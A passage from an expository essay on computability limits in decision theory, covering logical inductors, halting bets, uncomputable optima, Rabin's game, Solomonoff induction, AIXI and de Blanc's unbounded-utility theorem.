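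Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Every day it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits each to a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no such price.

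The same rule handles claims that refer to their own prices, which matters for an agent who has to predict herself. One example is the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and the share is underpriced; otherwise the claim is false and the share is worthless. Given a new claim of this kind each day, a logical inductor sets prices that get so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of it they will fall on.

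Demski's version replaces the utility function with a quantity that such a market estimates. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the estimate on day 4 is the average price of four claims: that the utility is above 0, above 1/4, above 1/2 and above 3/4. If the prices are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.55. On day n there are n such claims, so the estimates become finer. In the button example, the utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. Each claim is then true exactly when the agent ever presses the button, and the estimate comes to match the price of that event.

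These results are theoretical. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and their theorems give only poor bounds on how long an agent would have to wait for good prices.

### What the prices guarantee about halting

The criterion leads to three guarantees about lists of programs. Each requires an efficient method for writing down the nth program, but the program itself may take any amount of time to run.

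| Programs on the list | Claim priced on day n | Price as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| All halt | The nth program halts | Approaches $1 |
| All provably run forever | The nth program halts | Approaches $0 |
| All run forever, provably or not | The nth program halts within f(n) steps, for any computable function f | Approaches $0 |

The prices can therefore be accurate long before anyone could run the programs or find the proofs. This does not conflict with the halting theorem, because the guarantees apply to patterns and not to the price of a particular program on a particular day. They also include no date by which the prices will be good. The first two guarantees do not apply to a list that mixes programs that halt with programs that don't if no efficient method can find a pattern in it.

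For a single program, the price of "it halts" approaches $1 if the program halts, because running it to the end supplies a proof. The price approaches $0 if the axioms prove that the program runs forever. But some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove it, and for these the price settles above $0. If it fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share when the price dropped below $0.50, another when it dropped below $0.25, and so on, halving the threshold each time. The trader would spend less than $1 in total on an ever-growing number of shares, and the axioms could never rule out that all of them would pay out. A trader who sells shares at the price where it settles does not exploit the market, even though the program never halts. Its possible losses have no limit, because no proof ever rules out that it will have to pay $1 on every share it has sold.

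The simple program that predicts "never" until it detects a halt does better on this point, because it is eventually right about every program. But even when a program obviously halts after a billion steps, it predicts "never" until those steps are over. A logical inductor recognises patterns early, but the tradeoff is that it doesn't end up right about some programs that run forever.

One commenter proposed using a logical inductor to value programs by their results. The inductor would repeatedly estimate each program's utility, and its estimates would converge to the right value for every program that halts and to some value for each of the others. The agent could stop at any time and choose the program that looked best. Rice's theorem implies that no program can compute such utilities, but the agent would still have reasonable estimates to act on.

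### Why the agent might wait forever

In the simple example, an agent who relies on a logical inductor would press the button at once if she had any doubt that she would press it later. Demski grants that where waiting has a real benefit, such an agent "could totally procrastinate forever". Whether she will ever stop procrastinating may be a question that no program can settle in general, and logical induction does not guarantee that her beliefs about such questions will become correct.

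He does not work out an example, but the danger appears in the earlier one, where a first press on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is worth −10. Suppose the agent is certain that she will press the button some day. On day 5 a press is worth 9.8, while waiting is worth at least 9.83, the value of a press on day 6. She waits, and she has the same reason to wait on every later day. She never presses the button, but she also never observes anything that contradicts her belief, because each day she learns only that she has not pressed it so far.

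Her certainty is coherent if her beliefs need not be countably additive. She can assign probability 1/4 to first pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on, which adds up to only 1/2, and still assign probability 1 to pressing it some day. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers. The usual axioms of arithmetic do not rule out extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number, and she in effect expects to press the button on a day with such a number.

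If her beliefs came from a logical inductor, she could not be quite so certain. If she never presses the button and the axioms do not settle the matter, her probability of never pressing it stays above some positive number. With this utility function, the gain from waiting shrinks towards 0, so that lasting doubt would eventually make pressing the better choice, provided that she estimated the value of pressing correctly. But as Demski pointed out in the comments, an agent gets feedback only on what she does. An agent who always waits therefore has no experience of pressing that could correct a bad estimate. The third guarantee in the table does not solve this either, because she would learn not to expect a press before any deadline that a program can calculate but could still expect one eventually. Demski adds that people might object strongly if a system they had built behaved like this,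 and he leaves open how they could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.

### An alternative to one view

Anyone with probabilities and a utility function on worlds can calculate the values of events by averaging, so she loses nothing by valuing events instead. Demski had heard that one can also construct a utility function on worlds from any coherent values of events, by a method that gives no procedure for finding the function, but he had not found the construction. If the construction exists, an agent who values events may always have a utility function on worlds that matches her values, though perhaps neither she nor any program could evaluate it.

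One commenter concluded that Jeffrey's approach and utility functions are both reasonable, and that there is no "case against" utility functions. Demski largely agreed. He conceded that he had not made a good case against utility functions in his essay, and that he had argued only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one specific view that includes them.

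## Best choices that no program finds

An agent whose only utilities are 0 and 1 can still face choices that no program always makes correctly. Suppose someone shows her a program and pays her £1 if she correctly says whether it halts. Her utility is the number of pounds she receives. She knows how much she values each outcome, so her only difficulty is predicting which answer will earn the pound.

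### A rational agent as a halting oracle

An online essay, *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, uses this bet to argue that no program can be a rational agent:

1. A rational agent always chooses the option that is best according to her preferences.
2. If a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, the best option is the correct answer.
3. A rational agent would therefore answer correctly about every program, which would make her a halting oracle.
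4. No program is a halting oracle, so no program is a rational agent.

According to the essay, some part of such an agent would be performing hypercomputation, which is computation that no Turing machine can do.

Any program that answers every question about whether a program halts gets infinitely many wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a table could correct them, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A bookmaker who has the text of an agent's program can construct a bet that the agent is certain to lose, in the same way as the program q that defeats any supposed halting decider. Losing this bet doesn't show that the agent chose badly, because it would lose with either answer.

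### Correct answers and reasonable answers

The weak point of the argument is the word "best" in premise 1. Decision theorists ask which option had the highest expected utility given the information the agent had. If "best" instead means the option with the best actual result, then a walker who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry has chosen irrationally, even if rain was very likely.

Unlike a question about the weather, the question of whether a program halts is already settled by the program's text. The ideal agent of standard expected utility theory is certain of every mathematical truth, so for her the answer with the highest expected utility is always the correct one. The essay's argument therefore succeeds for this standard ideal, which no program can meet.

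The argument fails if a rational agent may be uncertain about mathematics. Suppose someone is offered £1 for correctly answering whether Antihydra halts. She should say NO, since the available arguments suggest that it never does. If it does halt, her answer will be wrong, but it would be odd to call her irrational. A program can meet this weaker standard by using a computable probability that the program it is asked about halts, such as a logical inductor's price. It can then answer YES if the probability is clearly above 1/2, NO if it is clearly below, and either if it is too close to tell.

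This standard is incomplete because it does not specify how much an agent must think before answering. Someone who glances at a ten-line program and guesses may be at fault even if her guess fits everything she has thought of so far.

The essay also discusses which program a rational agent would choose if she had to delegate her decisions. There may be no best one. Suppose she delegates bets on whether each program halts, and the nth bet pays £1/2ⁿ, for a total of £1. A program that just stores the first 20 correct answers is certain to earn all but a millionth of a pound. But no program earns the full pound, and correcting any program's first mistake gives a better program. If she limits the program's length, there are finitely many candidates, so at least one of them is best.

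### A dial with no computable best setting

The best choice can also be uncomputable when an agent knows exactly how her options affect her utility. Suppose she sets a dial to any number from 0 to 1, and a computable function gives the utility of each setting. *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011) defines such a function as one that has two programs. One approximates the utility of any setting that is a fraction, and the other calculates how close two settings must be for their utilities to differ by less than a given margin.

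With these programs, the agent can approximate the maximum utility as closely as she likes. She calculates how finely to divide the dial, approximates the utility at each division and takes the largest result. The same method finds a fraction whose utility is within any chosen tolerance of the maximum.

It may still be impossible to compute a setting that reaches the maximum exactly. The logician Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on an interval has its maximum at some computable number. According to Brattka, Lacombe and Specker independently proved in the 1950s that some do not. Here is one way to build such a function:

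1. Run all the programs in parallel, and ask the nth for a fraction within 1/2ⁿ⁺⁴ of the number it approximates. If it ever prints one, mark an interval of length 1/2ⁿ⁺² centred on that fraction.
2. Start with a utility of 0 for every setting. When the kth interval appears, lower the utility of each setting inside it by the distance to the nearer end of the interval, divided by 2ᵏ.

The function is computable because later intervals change it less and less. Every computable setting lies inside some interval, so its utility is below 0. But the intervals have a total length of at most 1/4, so they leave at least 3/4 of the dial uncovered. The uncovered settings have the maximum utility, 0, and none of them is computable.

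If the agent could choose every binary digit of the setting by tossing a coin, she would therefore have at least a 3/4 chance of a perfect setting, although no program can produce one. The example needs many best settings close together, because a best setting with no other near it is always computable. *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves this. It also proves that for every computable function on an interval, a program can approach at least one best setting from below, which makes that setting limit-computable.

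An agent with such a dial loses almost nothing, because she can get within a billionth of the maximum and know that she has done so.

### A winning strategy that no program plays

Coming close helps less in a game that an agent either wins or loses. In 1957 Michael Rabin described a three-move game in which one player can always win, but not by following a program. The survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives a short proof that works for any list of numbers with certain properties. The compressible numbers form such a list.

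Call a whole number compressible if some program less than half as long prints it, when both are written in binary. A 1 followed by a million zeros is compressible, but most numbers are not, because there are too few short programs to go round. A program can list all the compressible numbers by running every program in parallel and checking what each one prints. Alice and Bob then play as follows:

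1. Alice names a whole number a.
2. Bob names a whole number b.
3. Alice names a whole number c. She wins if a + b is the cth number on the list, and otherwise Bob wins.

A program can determine who wins the game by producing the list up to the cth number. Bob can always win, because there are infinitely many incompressible numbers. He picks one larger than a and chooses b to be the difference, so a + b is not on the list.

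Suppose that a program played a winning strategy for Bob. For every a, its reply b would make a + b incompressible. A slightly longer program could try a = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the first sum with more than N digits. N takes few digits to write, so if N is large enough, this program is less than half as long as the number it prints. That number would then be compressible, which contradicts the assumption.

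Bob can do very well by tossing coins, like the agent with the dial. If a has fewer than 100 binary digits, he can pick a 100-digit total at random. There are 2⁹⁹ such totals and fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs short enough to compress one, so his chance of losing is below 1 in 500 trillion. Tossing coins helps much less with the halting bets, where each question has only one right answer.

The survey also gives a simpler game, in which Alice names a number of steps and wins if a given program p halts within that many. She has a winning move exactly when p halts, so no program can decide, for every p, whether she can win.

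### Solomonoff induction

So far, the agent has known the rules of each problem. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction for someone who does not know what process is producing her data. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces it to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Occam's razor favours simpler explanations. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the method works like this:

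1. Treat every program as a possible source of the sequence, and give a program of n binary digits a weight of 1/2ⁿ.
2. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the data so far.
3. Predict the next digit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

Suppose only three programs remained, one of 20 digits that prints 0 next and two of 22 digits that print 1. The shorter program has four times the weight of each longer one, so the probability of 0 is 4/6, or 2/3.

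Solomonoff's method learns quickly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare it with a predictor that already knows the computable probabilities that generate the data. If that predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E. If a program generates the sequence without randomness, the method eventually stops making mistakes.

No program can carry out the method exactly. If one could, another program could use it to print a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the method assigns the lower probability. Since a program prints this sequence, the method should eventually predict it correctly, but its prediction is wrong at every digit.

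A program may run forever without printing its next digit, and no general method can detect this. The predictions are still limit-computable, because simulating more programs for longer makes the estimates converge to the true probabilities.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action at each step and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its action in four stages:

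1. It treats every program that could produce percepts in response to actions as a possible environment, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. It adjusts the weights to fit the actions and percepts so far.
3. It calculates the expected total reward of each possible action, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

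Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI discounts later ones to keep the total finite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence, proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI, but neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

To prove that AIXI is uncomputable, Leike and Hutter suppose that a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. AIXI gives every computable environment some positive weight, so let w be the weight of this one. As AIXI kept receiving 0, the average reward it expected from its current course would fall close to 0. A different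 action would have an expected average reward of at least w, so AIXI would eventually choose it. This is a contradiction, because AIXI cannot do anything other than what AIXI would do.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter argue that the theoretical model of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, so that a program can keep approaching it, because otherwise the model "would be useless to guide practical research".

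AIXI in its usual form does not meet this requirement, for two reasons. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Either would do, but detecting the tie is at least as hard as detecting indifference between options with computable utilities. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action within a fixed tolerance of the best.

The other reason is that Hutter's definition for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts, and AIXI would have to know which ones. Ignoring histories that end also leads to bad choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 before the environment ends, and another gives 0.01 and then nothing forever, an agent that follows this definition chooses the second because it doesn't count the reward of 1.

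Leike and Hutter therefore study a version that counts every reward the agent receives. The table gives their results for agents with an unlimited future. The "reference machine" determines each program's length and therefore its weight.

| Agent | Exactly best action | Action within a fixed tolerance of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, counting only endless histories | Not limit-computable on some reference machines | Not limit-computable on some reference machines, at least for small tolerances |
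| AIXI, counting every reward received | Uncomputable, and perhaps not limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |

The last row shows that most of the difficulty comes from having to consider every program as a possible environment, not from maximising over an endless future. If the environment is known, a program can ignore the distant future, where discounted rewards add almost nothing, and compare the actions over a limited period.

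For the version in the middle row, the tolerance can even shrink towards 0 over time at any rate that a program can calculate.

### Utilities other than total reward

Wyeth and Hutter let an agent like AIXI maximise any continuous utility function on histories instead of total reward. They have to decide what it means when a program that represents an environment stops producing percepts, because no program can exclude all such cases in advance. The stop could represent the agent's death, in which case the agent needs utilities for finite histories. Or it could mean only that the program, as a hypothesis, makes no further predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such a stop usually corresponds to death.

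In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. The first step's reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Suppose the agent doesn't know what follows a stop and assumes the worst possible continuation. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every step.

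| Meaning of a stop | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |

The agent should therefore play safe if a stop means death and take the risk if it means ignorance. The interpretation also affects what a program can determine. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if utilities are never negative and a program can approach them from below, then under the cautious rule a program can also approach the expected utility of the best policy from below. It can then confirm that this expected utility is above a given amount, but not always that it is below one. If a stop means death and rewards can be negative, even this may be impossible.

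### When payoffs grow faster than probabilities shrink

AIXI's total reward has an upper limit. Peter de Blanc proved that an agent with as wide a range of hypotheses as AIXI's needs such a limit if its utility function is computable. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considers an unknown environment that takes in a whole number and returns a whole number, like a box with endlessly many numbered buttons that displays a number whenever someone presses one.

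The agent has tried finitely many buttons. She gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what she has seen, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. De Blanc proved that if her utility function on the displayed numbers is computable, her expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If every utility lies between −100 and 100, the sum that defines any average of them converges, and the average lies in the same range.

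The other half holds because the utilities in some hypotheses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Suppose the agent's utility is the number displayed, and a hypothesis that takes 1,000 binary digits to write has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A thousand digits are enough to describe a six-state Turing machine, so one such hypothesis could be that the next button displays the number of steps taken by the machine that runs for more than 10↑↑15. Dividing that number by 10³⁰¹ still leaves an enormous number, which this hypothesis alone adds to the button's expected utility.

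Longer hypotheses never stop mattering. De Blanc takes the largest number that the first n programs can produce. Like the busy beaver function, it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, including the computable limit on how fast the probabilities can shrink. So infinitely many hypotheses each add or subtract at least 1, and the sum does not converge.

If the utilities are all positive, every untried button has infinite expected utility. If they can also be hugely negative, the expected utility may be undefined. In either case, expected utility gives the agent no reason to choose one untried button over another, even though her utility function is as easy to compute as reading a number off a display.

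If a utility function is bounded, expected utilities exist, but a program may not be able to approximate them. For example, the agent whose button is pressed when a random program halts has only two possible utilities, 10 and −10, but her expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which is uncomputable.

In the later paper that extends the theorem to repeated interaction, de Blanc lists other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. An agent could consider fewer hypotheses, care about something other than her own perceptions, or have an uncomputable utility function. For example, suppose she values a record of perceptions at the length of the shortest program that prints it. This utility is unbounded and uncomputable. But if the nth program has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, her expected utility is finite for any policy that a program can follow, because the number of digits needed to specify the nth program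 grows far more slowly than its probability shrinks. No unbounded computable utility function could give her finite expected utilities.

### A standard to approach or a mistaken account

Some researchers treat uncomputable ideals such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI as standards for real agents to approach. In a 1997 remark quoted in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Solomonoff called his method "a kind of 'gold standard'" despite its uncomputability. Such an ideal defines a good answer separately from any method for finding one, so people can use it to judge and improve the methods they have. Leike and Hutter mention applications that AIXI has inspired, including a 2011 program by Joel Veness and colleagues that approximates it.

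These ideals also have independent support. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives them from demands on an agent's behaviour, such as that its choices be rational and consistent over time. If those demands are reasonable, they remain reasonable even though no program meets them all.

Critics reply that a theory of rationality should guide agents' choices, and that nobody can be required to do what no program could do. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that nobody can build an AI system that uses Solomonoff prediction, although people have proposed it as a foundation for artificial intelligence. A person who answers a halting bet wrongly after careful thought is not obviously irrational.

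Critics can add that there is no single ideal to approach. Each reference machine weights the hypotheses differently and so defines a different version of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard but reports that a bad choice of weights can stop it from ever learning to act optimally. AIXI may then follow one policy forever, as long as that policy does not go too badly, even if a much better one is available.

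The case for an uncomputable ideal is strongest when a program can determine how far its answer falls short of the ideal, as with the dial. The case is weaker for AIXI, even in the version with limit-computable approximations, because an agent may have no way to tell how good her latest answer is. She still has a reason to prefer methods that approach the ideal, but she cannot use it to decide whether she has thought for long enough.

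Replacing the ideal with a requirement of computability has drawbacks too. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee require a decision rule to stop on every possible sequence of alternatives. As they acknowledge, this excludes the best strategy in a standard model of job search, which is to wait for a wage above a certain cutoff. That strategy is easy to follow, and although it never stops if no such wage is offered, the probability of that is 0.

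One compromise is to keep the ideal to score programs and ask which program an agent should use. One reader commenting on the essay about halting bets recommends Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which also argues that the ideal of a perfect agent needs to be limit-computable. Another participant agrees that it makes sense to look for ideals that programs can approximate. An agent could go further by limiting the length and running time of the programs she considers, which guarantees that one of them is best. However, there are more than 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 binary digits, so she could not find the best one by testing them all.
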